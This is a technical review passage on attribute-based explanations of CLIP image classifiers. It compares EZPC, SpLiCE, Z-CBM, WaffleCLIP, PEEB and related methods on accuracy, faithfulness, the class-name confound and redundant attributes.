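An experiment on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, shows that the two losses conflict. Ozdemir and colleagues trained on 80 of the classes and held out the other 20, then had the model choose among all 100. They summarised the results by the harmonic mean of the accuracy on each group, which is low if either accuracy is low. CLIP scored 0.693. With A untrained, accuracy was 1.3% on the 80 classes and zero on the other 20. Training with the reconstruction loss alone matched CLIP's score, but the directions drifted from their names. With both losses the score was 0.682. Raising λ to 100 recovered most of the difference, but unrelated attributes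 then appeared among the top contributions, so keeping the directions close to their names lowers the score by roughly 0.011.

The following example uses invented numbers and only four attributes to show how EZPC might classify the photo of a yellow eggplant.

| Attribute | Image activation | "Lemon" activation | "Eggplant" activation | Contribution to lemon | Contribution to eggplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
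| yellow | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| purple | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| glossy | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| a fruit bowl | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Total | | | | 0.49 | 0.35 |

EZPC predicts "lemon". Explaining this prediction requires comparing the last two columns, not just reading the lemon column. "Yellow" puts lemon ahead by 0.25, "a fruit bowl" adds 0.06, and "glossy" and "purple" together subtract 0.17, leaving a final margin of 0.14.

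The fruit bowl attribute contributes more to lemon than "glossy" does, although the image activates it only half as strongly, because the word "lemon" activates it more strongly. Each contribution is the product of the image and class activations, and both can be negative, so an attribute that fits neither the image nor the class can count in the class's favour. SpLiCE rules out negative weights but EZPC does not, so it helps to show the image and class activations alongside each contribution.

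### A bottleneck without CLIP

A similar calculation can explain classifiers that have no text encoder. Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, leave an ordinary image classifier unchanged and train a small network to convert its image features into vectors that can be compared with the output of a separate text encoder. The network is trained to match the classifier's own probabilities over its classes, so training needs images and class names but no labels. Across 40 ImageNet classifiers, the conversion lowered accuracy by an average of about 0.2 points.

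The second step requires no training. It compares the converted image vector f with a list of attributes, compares the attributes with the class names, and multiplies the results. If the rows of C are the attribute embeddings and the rows of U the class embeddings, the scores are

(f Cᵀ)(C Uᵀ) = f (CᵀC) Uᵀ

Without attributes, the scores would be f Uᵀ. The attributes add only the matrix CᵀC in the middle, and if that were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the scores would be the same. EZPC's score has the same form, with AAᵀ in the middle. An explanation of this kind is therefore exact only if the attribute directions, taken together, do not stretch some parts of the embedding space more than others. A list of English phrases is unlikely to satisfy this by chance. EZPC's untrained matrix failed completely on CLIP embeddings, whereas Sammani and colleagues lost only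 a few points with untrained attributes and a different text encoder, with a standard ResNet-50 falling from 76.1% to 73.9%.

Their best model reached 86.4% on ImageNet, compared with 79.5% for the best CLIP-based bottleneck in their comparison. Much of that lead comes from the underlying classifier, which was trained on labelled ImageNet images and scored 87.5% before conversion. The method explains this classifier but does not make it zero-shot, so it can still recognise only the classes it was trained on.

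### Accuracy and speed

Ozdemir and colleagues compared EZPC, Z-CBM and SpLiCE on five datasets, using the smaller ResNet-50 version of CLIP. The table gives harmonic means as defined above. The last column shows the share of images to which EZPC and CLIP assigned the same class.

| Dataset | CLIP | EZPC | Z-CBM | SpLiCE | EZPC's agreement with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 0.693 | 0.682 | 0.585 | 0.389 | 92.92% |
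| ImageNet-1k (all 1,000 classes) | 0.530 | 0.481 | 0.462 | 0.300 | 72.37% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photos of objects) | 0.408 | 0.403 | 0.365 | 0.270 | 80.26% |
| CUB (birds) | 0.474 | 0.465 | 0.189 | 0.070 | 84.03% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.362 | 0.352 | 0.357 | 0.282 | 79.92% |

EZPC scores within about 0.01 of CLIP on four datasets but falls 0.049 short on ImageNet-1k. It beats SpLiCE on every dataset, and Z-CBM on all except scenes.

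The low scores for Z-CBM and SpLiCE should be read with some caution. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' test on an earlier edition of the bird dataset, Z-CBM nearly equalled CLIP, but in the table it loses more than half of CLIP's accuracy on birds. Ozdemir and colleagues ran the official code with its default settings, but with a different version of CLIP from Yamaguchi and colleagues' default, ViT-B/32. The best value of λ may well differ between the two versions, so retuning it would have made the comparison fairer.

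EZPC also had an advantage, because it trained on images from 80% of the classes in each dataset, while SpLiCE and Z-CBM train on none. A stricter test is to train the matrix on one dataset and use it on another. After training on ImageNet-100, EZPC scored slightly below CLIP on both CIFAR-100 (36.3% against 38.7%) and birds (46.1% against 47.1%).

EZPC is fast because it adds only a matrix multiplication to CLIP. On an Nvidia H100 processor, Ozdemir and colleagues measured these median times per image:

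| Method | Attribute step alone | Whole process |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | – | 5.77 ms |
| EZPC | 0.0006 ms | 5.90 ms |
| SpLiCE | 4.50 ms | 338.51 ms |
| Z-CBM | 97.55 ms | 542.34 ms |

EZPC's extra time is too small to distinguish from random variation. SpLiCE's attribute step and CLIP's own processing add up to about 10 ms, and the published procedure does not account for the other 328 ms of SpLiCE's reported time. About 440 ms of Z-CBM's time are also unaccounted for, and Yamaguchi and colleagues had measured only 55 ms for the whole process on an older processor. EZPC is faster because it does no fitting for each image, but the reported factors of 59 and 94 may depend heavily on how the programs were run.

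### Agreement with CLIP

For someone who wants to explain CLIP's decisions, agreement with CLIP is more informative than accuracy, because two equally accurate classifiers can still disagree. Each can be right where the other is wrong, or both can be wrong in different ways. On CIFAR-100, EZPC's harmonic mean is only 0.005 below CLIP's, but the two give different answers for one image in five. On ImageNet-1k, they differ on more than a quarter of the images.

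Ozdemir and colleagues suggest that agreement is lower on ImageNet-1k because its many classes are more ambiguous. This is plausible, since a small change in score can swap two similar dog breeds. When EZPC and CLIP disagree on an image, EZPC's contributions explain an answer that CLIP did not give.

They also report the rank correlation between EZPC's and CLIP's orderings of all classes, which is 0.994 on ImageNet-100 and 0.924 on ImageNet-1k. These figures are high partly because most classes are easy to rule out. A stricter measure, Kendall's correlation among CLIP's 50 top-ranked classes, falls from 0.904 on ImageNet-100 to 0.536 on ImageNet-1k. The Kullback–Leibler divergences, 0.000006 and 0.00008, are weak evidence of agreement because the published formula omits the rescaling that CLIP normally applies before it converts similarities into probabilities. Without it, all classes receive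 almost the same probability, so two models can choose different classes with hardly any divergence between them.

Agreement also depends on the size of the attribute pool. With 250 randomly chosen attributes, EZPC agreed with CLIP on 69% of ImageNet-100 images, rising to 89% with 1,000 and 93% with all 4,751. EZPC would therefore agree with CLIP noticeably less often if the pool were small enough for a person to read in full, at least if the attributes were chosen at random.

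### What "faithful by construction" covers

Ozdemir and colleagues describe EZPC's explanations as "faithful to the model's decision process by construction". This is correct if "the model" means EZPC, because EZPC's score is defined as the sum of the attribute contributions and nothing else can influence it. The guarantee does not extend to CLIP, which compares the image and class embeddings directly without calculating attribute activations.

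Even when EZPC and CLIP choose the same class, they may do so for different reasons. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) did not test CLIP, but it found a related problem in neural networks that predict numbers. Simple surrogates could match a network's outputs closely on average and still miss what made the network more accurate than simple models. In several cases, such a surrogate predicted the real data worse than a linear model trained directly on that data.

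One solution is to classify with the surrogate itself. If EZPC makes the decision, its contributions account for that decision exactly, and changing an activation changes the result predictably. EZPC is nearly as accurate as CLIP on ImageNet-100 but about five points less accurate on ImageNet-1k. SpLiCE and Z-CBM can be used the same way, since their rebuilt embeddings can replace the originals.

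Another solution is to design the classifier so that it needs no surrogate. In *FaCT* (2025), the model's own class score is a weighted sum of concept activations, with weights that depend on the image. The concepts' contributions therefore add up to that score, and each can be traced back to the pixels. This doesn't help with an existing CLIP model, which was not built that way.

### Whether a direction still matches its name

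Attribute contributions can add up exactly to a classifier's score even if the attributes are misnamed. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) call an attribute's value faithful if it matches whether the attribute is actually present, which differs from how Ozdemir and colleagues use the word. They show that accuracy is a poor test of this kind of faithfulness, since in their experiments classifiers built on meaningless random directions could be about as accurate as those built on named attributes.

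One can recover two numbers from their sum and difference, whatever the sum and difference are called. Similarly, enough random measurements of an embedding preserve the information in it, and a trained final layer can recover that information and classify as before. EZPC has no separate final layer, but its training can adjust the directions themselves, so using the reconstruction loss alone could match CLIP's accuracy even as the directions lost their meaning.

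The matching loss limits this drift but does not prevent it. After training on ImageNet-100, the cosine similarity between a learned direction and the text embedding that named it averaged 0.65 (an angle of about 49 degrees) and ranged from 0.56 to 0.82. Ozdemir and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that each direction keeps its original meaning.

That conclusion is doubtful because, in the same analysis, the text embeddings of two different attributes had an average cosine similarity of 0.69. CLIP's text embeddings are all fairly alike, so a learned direction is no closer to its own name than one attribute's name typically is to another's. The directions may still have kept what distinguishes each attribute, since they could all have shifted in a similar way. Testing this would require checking whether each direction is closer to its own name than to the other 4,750, which the reported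 averages do not show.

Some direct evidence indicates that the directions match their names. The images with the highest activation for "a red background" contain a lot of red, and those for "large wings" show birds. In photographs of indigo buntings, which are blue, the activation for "a blue-gray body" peaked on the bird in 96.7% of cases, while the activation for "a red face" did so in 1.7%. But the researchers picked these attributes by hand, and the measurements cover a single species, so the results show that some of the 4,751 directions match their names but don't establish how many.

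The explanations contain clear mistakes. For photographs of cardinals, EZPC correctly listed "a red crest on the head" but also listed "a pack of dholes" (dholes are wild dogs). Ozdemir and colleagues suggest noise in CLIP's embeddings or gaps in the vocabulary as possible causes.

For a picture labelled "sea", the top ten attributes included a hammock and a paddleboard, neither of which was in the picture. This is probably because an attribute's contribution is the product of its image activation and its class activation. The word "sea" may activate "a hammock" strongly because the two often appear together in holiday captions, so a modest activation from the image is enough to put it on the list. The hammock does add to EZPC's score, so the explanation is faithful in Ozdemir and colleagues' sense, but a reader who takes the list as a description of the photograph will be misled.

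An attribute that seems out of place can also reflect an association the classifier has learned. For a dumbbell, Sammani and colleagues' method ranked "lift arm on the side" first. Most training images of dumbbells show an arm lifting one, and earlier research had found that classifiers associate the two. The classifier could also have learned to associate hammocks with the sea, but the list of contributions alone doesn't show whether it did or whether a direction was badly named.

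The top ten attributes are also only a small part of the calculation. On ImageNet-100, an average of 490 attributes per image (median 190) each contributed more than 0.01 to the score. For one picture of a keyboard, the top ten contributions ranged only from 0.028, for "a black or dark-colored square", to 0.025, for "a watch face". With differences this small, the order of the list means little, and removing the first attribute would barely change the total.

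## Whether the attributes or the class name produce the answer

An attribute list explains a decision only if the attributes affect it. In 2022, Menon and Vondrick reported that the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP scored 58.46% on ImageNet with class names alone and 62.97% with attributes added. But every attribute prompt also contained the class name, and each class had several prompts instead of one. The 4.51-point gain could therefore come from the attributes, from the new wording around the name, or from averaging over several prompts.

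*Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (Gare, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "class-name confound" when accuracy that comes from the class name looks like evidence for the attributes in the same prompt. Researchers have tried to separate the two effects by replacing the attributes with random words, swapping attributes between classes, and removing the class names.

### Random words instead of attributes

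WaffleCLIP, a method that Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Waffling around for Performance*, keeps the class name and the sentence around it but replaces the attribute with nonsense. The filler is either random words, such as "foot loud", or random characters, such as "jmhj, !J#m". Each class gets 30 of these prompts, and CLIP averages their scores as it would for real attributes. The results for ViT-B/32 were:

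| Prompts for each class | ImageNet | Birds (CUB) | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A photo of a" and the class name | 62.01% | 51.28% | 57.34% |
| Class name with GPT-3's attributes | 63.12% | 52.47% | 58.56% |
| Class name with random text | 63.31% | 52.38% | 58.57% |

With two other versions of CLIP, the attributes beat random text by only 0.2 and 0.6 points. Random text therefore reproduces most or all of the gain.

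The first row also shows that the original gain depended on a weak baseline. Menon and Vondrick compared their prompts with the bare class name. Adding "A photo of a" raises that baseline from 58.46% to 62.01% and cuts the attributes' lead from 4.51 points to 1.11.

Attributes and random words can be equally accurate and still affect CLIP's predictions differently. Roth and colleagues counted the images whose prediction switched between right and wrong when they moved from plain CLIP to each method. Real attributes changed considerably more predictions than random text did, even on datasets where random text was more accurate. The attributes influence CLIP, but many of the changes they cause are new errors.

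### Why averaging helps whatever the prompts say

A text embedding depends on the wording of the whole prompt as well as on the class. Suppose a photo of a lemon gets the following scores from three differently worded prompts per class (the numbers are invented):

| Class | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Lime | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

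A classifier that used only the first prompt would answer "lime". The mean gives "lemon", even if none of the prompts mentions colour or skin.

More generally, write the embedding of prompt i for class k as mₖ + eₖᵢ, where mₖ is what all prompts for the class have in common and eₖᵢ is the effect of one particular wording. With n prompts, the average score for image embedding v is

v · mₖ + (1/n) × Σ (v · eₖᵢ)

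If the wording effects are independent and average to zero, the variance of the second term is 1/n of its value for a single prompt. Real prompts resemble one another, so the reduction is smaller, but averaging still reduces the variance whether the endings are meaningful or meaningless. This also explains why Radford and colleagues gained accuracy from 80 templates that contained no details specific to any class.

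Two further experiments support this account. Roth and colleagues replaced the mean with the highest attribute score, so that a class could win on its single best-matching attribute. Average accuracy over 11 datasets fell from 56.05% to 54.74%, slightly below plain CLIP's 55.01%, whereas the change should have worked well if the benefit came from recognising a telling attribute. They also added random noise directly to the embedding of the ordinary prompt, which brought no gain, as expected from the formula. Random words help because they produce different prompts, while noise centred on one prompt averages back to that prompt, including its particular wording effect.

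Some phrases without visual content help for another reason. Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024), in *If CLIP Could Talk*, trained a language model to write descriptions that CLIP rates as similar to photos of each class. On a dataset of flowers, CLIP's accuracy was 63.31% with the 80 standard templates and 73.65% with these descriptions. Yet 45% of the descriptions gave no information about the flower, such as "Click to enlarge photo of" followed by a name. Of the informative ones, 64% described something non-visual, such as where a species lives. The training used images of the classes, so this is not a zero-shot gain. But it shows that CLIP can rate a phrase as very similar to a photo even when the phrase describes nothing in it, perhaps because similar phrases accompany photographs on the web.

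### Swapping attributes between classes

If the attributes matter, giving a blue jay the attributes of a tern should cause errors. In *PEEB*, Pham, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this on the 200 bird species of CUB by replacing each attribute with one from an arbitrary other class. They ran the test on Menon and Vondrick's classifier, with and without class names, and on their own classifier, PEEB, which never uses class names.

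| Classifier | Correct attributes | Swapped attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Menon and Vondrick's, with class names | 53.78% | 52.88% |
| Menon and Vondrick's, without class names | 5.89% | 0.59% |
| PEEB, without class names | 64.33% | 0.88% |

When the prompt includes the class name, swapping in another species' attributes lowers accuracy by less than one point. A user reading the scores for a correctly identified blue jay could therefore be looking at a tern's attributes. Without names, the same swap lowers accuracy almost to the 0.5% expected from guessing. The attributes contain some information about the species, but the name has far more influence on the answer when both are present.

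*Grad-ECLIP* (2025) offers a partial explanation. It finds that CLIP scores a phrase with the right object word but a wrong attribute about as highly as the object word alone, while a correct attribute usually raises the score. "Blue jay" therefore keeps most of its score whatever attributes follow it. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) also changed labels and attributes separately, and found that CLIP prioritises the label.

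The result for birds does not hold on ImageNet. When Roth and colleagues exchanged whole attribute lists between classes, ImageNet accuracy fell from 63.12% to 59.62%, below the 62.01% for plain CLIP. On birds, the same exchange changed almost nothing (52.47% against 52.52%). This is probably because another bird's list still describes a bird, whereas an ImageNet exchange can give a dog the attributes of a school bus. Many attributes also contain words closely tied to their class. CLIP therefore seems to capture the general subject of an attribute list better than the details that separate similar classes, which a user would usually want to inspect.

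### Removing the class names

A more direct test is to delete the class names and classify with CLIP from the attributes alone. Gare and colleagues did this on ImageNet with Menon and Vondrick's attribute lists and the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. Accuracy fell from 59.47% to 15.50%. Guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, so the attributes are informative, but they cannot account for most of the original accuracy.

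An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *Investigating the Role of Attribute Context in Vision-Language Models for Object Recognition*, Buettner and Kovashka (2023) replaced every class name with "an object" and concluded that attributes alone are an ineffective way to describe a class.

How much survives depends on the dataset and on the style of the description. Baron, Tankel and colleagues (2024), in *Real Classification by Description*, replaced each name with a broader term, such as "bird" for "rhinoceros auklet". They compared short attributes in Menon and Vondrick's style with longer, freer sentences. These are their figures for the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP:

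| Dataset | Name only | Name and short attributes | Short attributes only | Longer sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 65.6% | 70.1% | 5.5% | 26.5% |
| Pets | 87.9% | 93.4% | 17.1% | 49.0% |
| Cars | 72.1% | 72.9% | 7.6% | 12.1% |
| Birds | 62.6% | 63.7% | 3.6% | 19.8% |
| Flowers | 72.3% | 75.8% | 5.6% | 24.4% |
| Food | 78.7% | 84.7% | 40.4% | 65.0% |

Food keeps the most accuracy, possibly because its descriptions can mention ingredients, which CLIP can also recognize by name. Longer sentences give higher accuracy throughout, but they combine several properties in one score, so a user learns less about each property.

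Removing class names is a harsh test, and a low score can have more than one cause. Without a name, a relative attribute such as "long tail" has no reference point. Many classes also share attributes such as "four legs", and a short list of shared attributes cannot separate 1,000 classes even if CLIP recognises every attribute perfectly.

Changing the name instead of deleting it avoids part of this objection. Pham and colleagues replaced common bird names with scientific ones, such as "painted bunting" with "Passerina ciris". The prompts still named the right species, but in words that were rare in CLIP's training data. Plain CLIP's accuracy fell from 52.02% to 5.95%, and that of Menon and Vondrick's classifier fell from 53.78% to 7.66%. Correct attributes added less than two points when the name was unfamiliar, even though a description should help most in that case.

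The confound also affects attempts to grade attributes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared how well attribute sets align with images and how accurately they classify. It found fairly clear trends in the two measures when class names were removed, but no consistent pattern when they were left in. Ranking attribute lists by standard accuracy may therefore reflect something other than the quality of the attributes.

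### Whether CLIP can recognise the attributes

The scores are low partly because CLIP often fails to recognise the attributes. Baron and colleagues gave it photographs of birds and six statements about one part of the bird, such as statements that each named a different wing colour. CLIP picked the right statement 33% of the time, against 17% for guessing. On average it did better with colour and size (38% each) than with shape (23%).

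GPT-4-vision, a multimodal language model, reached 72% for colour, 81% for shape and 74% for size. These figures may overstate how well it sees these attributes, because the text version of GPT-4 supplied the correct answers for each species. GPT-4-vision could have recognised the bird and recalled what GPT-4 associates with it. Still, CLIP's result suggests that better attribute lists alone would not solve the problem.

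Further training helps somewhat. Baron and colleagues trained CLIP on pictures of other kinds of objects with descriptions that omitted their names, which raised its average on colour from 38% to 46% and on shape from 23% to 33%. Saha, Van Horn and Maji (2024), in *Improved Zero-Shot Classification by Adapting VLMs with Text Descriptions*, found that training on attributes improved accuracy by 4–5% on average for new categories of birds and flowers, but adding attributes only at test time did not improve it.

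### Descriptions that add something to the name

A name may be the best single clue and still leave room for attributes to help. Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, designed a test for this. Each class has exactly one prompt with its name, and all its other descriptions are free of names. Apart from a constant factor, the class score is

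w × (similarity to the name prompt) + (mean similarity to the descriptions)

where w sets the weight of the name. Because the name appears only once, the descriptions can no longer help by producing many variants of it.

Under these conditions, GPT-3's attributes barely helped. With ViT-B/32, they raised plain CLIP's score from 61.87% to 61.99% on ImageNet and from 51.69% to 51.79% on birds, even though Ma and colleagues reported results using the best value of w for each dataset. The gain on satellite images was larger, from 40.92% to 43.31%.

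Their own method chooses the descriptions with the help of sample images:

1. CLIP uses the class names to make a shortlist of likely classes for the image.
2. For each class on the shortlist, the method looks up how similar every description in the pool is, on average, to sample photos of that class and of its rivals.
3. It keeps the five descriptions that favour the class most strongly over its rivals.
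4. CLIP chooses among the shortlisted classes with the name prompts and these descriptions.

The description "is a seabird" would not help to separate an albatross from a penguin, but "sailing through the air" might. Selecting from GPT-3's existing descriptions raised accuracy to 62.57% on ImageNet, 53.80% on birds and 49.89% on satellite images. Ma and colleagues conclude that the meaning of descriptions does help if the right ones are selected.

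One of their control experiments weakens this conclusion for some datasets. On flowers, the method scored 66.37% with GPT-3's descriptions and 66.12% with a random pool, compared with 62.81% for plain CLIP, so the sample images seem to have supplied nearly all of the gain. On satellite images, the random pool brought no gain, so the meaning of the words mattered much more.

Ma and colleagues also set w to zero, which removes the name from the final score. Descriptions assigned by a language model then scored 11.65% on ImageNet, randomly assigned ones 0.08%, and the selected descriptions 50.16%. The last figure still depends on class names, because the selected descriptions were used only to choose among three classes that CLIP had already shortlisted by name. CLIP's first choice by name was right more often (61.87%).

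### Matching descriptions to body parts

PEEB avoids the confound by leaving class names out entirely. It describes every bird species by 12 parts, such as beak, throat and wings, with one description for each part written by GPT-4. It builds on OWL-ViT, a model that finds objects and parts in an image from their names, and classifies a photo as follows:

1. The image encoder produces an embedding for each patch of the photo.
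2. For each of the 12 part names, PEEB selects the patch embedding that matches best.
3. A small network converts the selected embeddings so that PEEB can compare them with text.
4. PEEB takes the dot product of each part's embedding with the description of that part, for every species.
5. The sum of the 12 products is the species' score, and the highest score wins.

The beak is therefore compared only with descriptions of beaks, whereas CLIP compares every attribute with the whole image. Because only the descriptions distinguish one species from another, swapping them reduces accuracy from 64.33% to 0.88%. For the same reason, a user can add a species by writing 12 descriptions.

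This shows that the text controls PEEB's answer, but not that PEEB understands the text as a person would. Pham and colleagues trained it on about 290,000 photos of nearly 11,000 species, pairing each photo with descriptions of its species. They tested it on held-out photos of species from the training set, so PEEB could have learned some descriptions as if they were names. If it had learned to link "orange throat" with photos of a species whose throat is brown, the phrase would still help to identify that species, and swapping it would still cause errors.

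This concern is realistic because many descriptions are wrong. When Pham and colleagues checked 20 species by hand, 45% of GPT-4's descriptions did not match the bird. However, correcting some descriptions improved accuracy for the affected species by about ten points, which would be hard to explain if PEEB used the descriptions only as arbitrary codes.

A stricter test uses species absent from training. In this test, PEEB scored 41.74% on one standard split of CUB and 20.31% on a harder split, whose test species differ more from the training species. The best earlier methods in the comparison scored 39.10% and 15.50%. These figures are not directly comparable with 64.33% because the sets of classes differ, but they suggest that PEEB can make limited use of descriptions of unfamiliar birds.

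PEEB needs considerable training. Pre-training took about 24 hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors, and dogs required a separate model with its own set of six parts. The approach also needs classes that share a set of visible parts, as birds do, so it does not suit the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes. PEEB may still give a hidden part a score.

### Letting images choose the attributes

Gare and colleagues leave CLIP unchanged and choose different attributes for it. They argue that an attribute list written from a class name describes the typical case, which may not match the pictures. For example, GPT-3 describes strawberries as red, but the strawberries in ImageNet-Sketch are colourless line drawings, for which "heart-shaped" and "dotted" work better.

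The method scores every attribute in a pool against a set of labelled images, without using class names. It then trains a simple linear classifier on these scores and ranks the attributes for each class by the classifier's weights. To classify a new image, CLIP averages the image's similarities to the attributes kept for each class. The table gives ImageNet accuracy without class names for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP.

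| Attributes for each class | Images used for selection | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's original list | None | 15.50% |
| Best five from GPT-3's pool | ImageNet training images | 19.40% |
| Best five from a larger pool | ImageNet training images | 23.80% |
| Full weighted list from GPT-3's pool | 16 per class | 18.06% |
| Full weighted list from the larger pool | 16 per class | 45.53% |

The larger pool combines the vocabularies of two datasets of visual attributes. The increase from 15.50% to 19.40% comes from selection alone, because the pool and the model are the same. GPT-3's pool therefore contained more useful attributes than GPT-3 listed for each class.

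Gare and colleagues' figures do not support their stronger conclusion that the selection, "not the vocabulary", makes attributes informative. With full weighted lists and 16 images per class, switching to the larger pool raised accuracy from 18.06% to 45.53%, far more than selection alone did. The weights mattered little, since the larger pool reached 45.25% without them.

Reaching 45.53% also required 16 labelled images per class, or 16,000 across ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the classifier is no longer zero-shot. An ordinary linear classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings with the same number of images scored 57.10%, and CLIP with only the class names scored 55.31%. Using attributes therefore lowers accuracy by about 10 points even when the labelled images are available.

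Five attributes per class are easy to inspect but reach only 23.80% accuracy, while the full lists are much longer and harder to read. Accuracy from a long list is also weaker evidence that each attribute measures what it describes, because a trained classifier can recover much information even from a large pool of random strings.

For these reasons, Gare and colleagues recommend using attributes alongside class names. When they restored the names, their best 100 attributes per class scored 60.80%, against 59.47% for GPT-3's lists. They do not treat the higher score as evidence for the attributes, because averaging could explain it. They suggest that any study claiming to explain decisions through attributes should also report accuracy without class names.

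### Models that state their reasons in prose

Multimodal language models can name a bird and explain the choice, and they can also classify images from descriptions. *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives such models an image and class descriptions in place of class names. It then either measures how likely the model is to answer "Yes" to each description or prompts it to choose the best one. Even without class names in the prompt, a model might recognise a blue jay, use what it learned in training about how blue jays look, and choose the matching description without checking each attribute in the photo.

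Chen, Li and Peng (2026) built the benchmark *VIGOR* to test whether models focus on the right part of an image when they process a word. They assembled 1,000 images and 31,433 masks, each marking the pixels that show a particular colour, texture, object, action or other feature. They gave every model the same accurate caption for an image and compared each word's mask with the model's attention, the internal weights that show how strongly the word draws on each region.

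The test covered 26 open models with 1 to 38 billion parameters and used two measures. Pointing accuracy is the share of cases in which the most-attended pixel lies inside the mask. Average precision measures how well the whole attention map matches the mask. The table shows the best score of any model in each category, so the scores in one row may come from two models.

| Type of feature | Average precision | Pointing accuracy |
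|---|---|---|
| Colours, edges and curves | 39.6 | 48.9% |
| Textures, materials and shapes | 19.3 | 23.9% |
| Objects and parts | 36.9 | 46.6% |
| Actions and spatial relations | 34.2 | 40.8% |
| All features | 31.2 | 38.7% |
| Random attention, all features | 5.8 | 5.7% |

Even in the best model, the strongest attention fell outside the correct region in most cases. Texture and shape, which matter for telling similar classes apart, had the lowest scores. Larger models were not reliably better. InternVL3.5 reached an average precision of 30.6 with 8 billion parameters and 30.0 with 38 billion. Training models to locate objects in their answers raised average precision by at most 0.2.

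Low scores do not prove that a model's stated reasons are false. The captions were correct by design, so a model could associate "striped" with the wrong region of a picture that does contain stripes. In the main test, the models also did not write the captions or classify anything. Attention is an indirect measure, since a region that receives little of it may still affect the answer. Chen and colleagues chose it because it matched the masks better than the alternatives they tried. The masks also contain errors, and human reviewers approved of them in 82.6% of ratings.

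The scores appear to be related to reliability, since across 16 models, those with higher average precision also tended to do better on tests of whether a model describes things that are not in the picture (correlation 0.70). VIGOR did not include the strongest closed models, which may perform better. For the open models it tested, a correct and fluent reason is weak evidence that the model used the visible feature named in that reason.

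## Redundant attributes

Even when attributes determine a classifier's answer, several of them may carry largely the same information. In an EZPC explanation published by Ozdemir and colleagues for a picture of a pickup truck, the top two attributes are "cars" and "car", and the top ten also include "a vehicle", "passenger cars", "motor vehicle" and "motorized vehicle". A reader learns little more from these six attributes than that the picture shows a vehicle, and deleting "car" to change the answer leaves the other five in place.

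### Kinds of overlap

The simplest kind of overlap is repeated wording, where one of the two phrases can be deleted without losing anything. EZPC's explanation for a loggerhead shrike contains both "a black cap on its head" and "a black cap on the head", and its list for couches has both "arm rests on either side" and "armrests on either side". For these datasets, Ozdemir and colleagues merged two attribute lists and removed the duplicates, but evidently missed phrases that differed by a word or a space.

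Near-synonyms such as "yellow" and "golden" need more thought, because the difference may matter for dogs but not for fruit. Opposites can also be redundant, since the answer to one gives the answer to the other. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (2024), which works with text such as medical notes, counts "the patient smokes" and its negation as the same attribute. It treats two attributes as matching if the correlation between their values is above 0.5 or below −0.5.

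Other attributes differ in meaning but occur together. Gare and colleagues give the example of "ripe" and "red", where an object that scores high on one also scores high on the other. Deleting either would lose information, because a green apple can be ripe.

Finally, CLIP may fail to separate attributes that a person can easily tell apart. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared CLIP's scores for images with and without a given animal part, such as a head, tail or paw. In 40–50% of cases, the images without the part scored higher. If the scores for "tail" and "paw" both mostly measure how much an image resembles a fox, they will overlap even when the image shows only one of those parts. Editing the attribute list cannot fix this, because the problem is in the encoder.

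### How duplicates distort an explanation

SpLiCE and Z-CBM explain an image by finding weights for attribute embeddings so that their sum approximates the image embedding. If two attributes have the same embedding c, then

w₁c + w₂c = (w₁ + w₂)c

and only the total weight affects the fit. A total of 0.6 could appear as 0.6 and 0, as 0.3 and 0.3, or, if the method allows negative weights, as 2.6 and −2. The prediction is the same each time, but the reader would get three different impressions of how much "yellow" mattered. The lasso penalty rules out the last split because it adds up the sizes of the weights. It does not choose between the first two, which both add up to 0.6.

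Real phrases are rarely identical, so one way of splitting the weight between them usually fits best, but the difference can be tiny. For a photograph of a West Highland white terrier, Yamaguchi and colleagues compared lasso with ordinary regression, which has no penalty. Ordinary regression gave "wheaten terrier mix" a weight of 2.65 and "white wheaten dog" 2.47, while the largest weight under lasso was 0.43. An image embedding has length 1, so weights above 2 on such similar phrases can only fit if negative weights elsewhere cancel most of their effect. Ordinary regression can do this in many ways because Z-CBM retrieves 2,048 phrases to fit an embedding of only 512 numbers.

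EZPC instead calculates each attribute's activation separately, so duplicates do not have to share a weight. "Cars" contributes 0.031 to the score for the pickup truck and "car" contributes 0.030, so similar evidence counts twice and takes up two places in the top ten. Depending on the method, a property with many names can therefore look more or less important than it is. Adding up the contributions of all the phrases for a property gives a more reliable figure than the contribution of any one phrase.

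### Deleting one of several synonyms

In the earlier invented example, CLIP mistook a yellow eggplant for a lemon, and deleting "yellow" from lemon's attribute list corrected the answer. Gare and colleagues found this kind of mistake when they tested CLIP on fruit and vegetables in unusual colours. Its accuracy fell from 81.02% on ordinary pictures to 51.25%, and its prediction for a yellow eggplant shifted towards "lemon".

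Suppose the lemon list also contains two synonyms of "yellow", each with a score of 0.30. The scores for "oval" (0.26) and "dimpled skin" (0.20) and the eggplant mean (0.24) stay the same.

| Lemon list | Lemon mean | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with one "yellow" | 0.253 | Lemon |
| With two synonyms added | 0.272 | Lemon |
| After deleting one of the three colour words | 0.265 | Lemon |
| After deleting two | 0.253 | Lemon |
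| After deleting all three | 0.230 | Eggplant |

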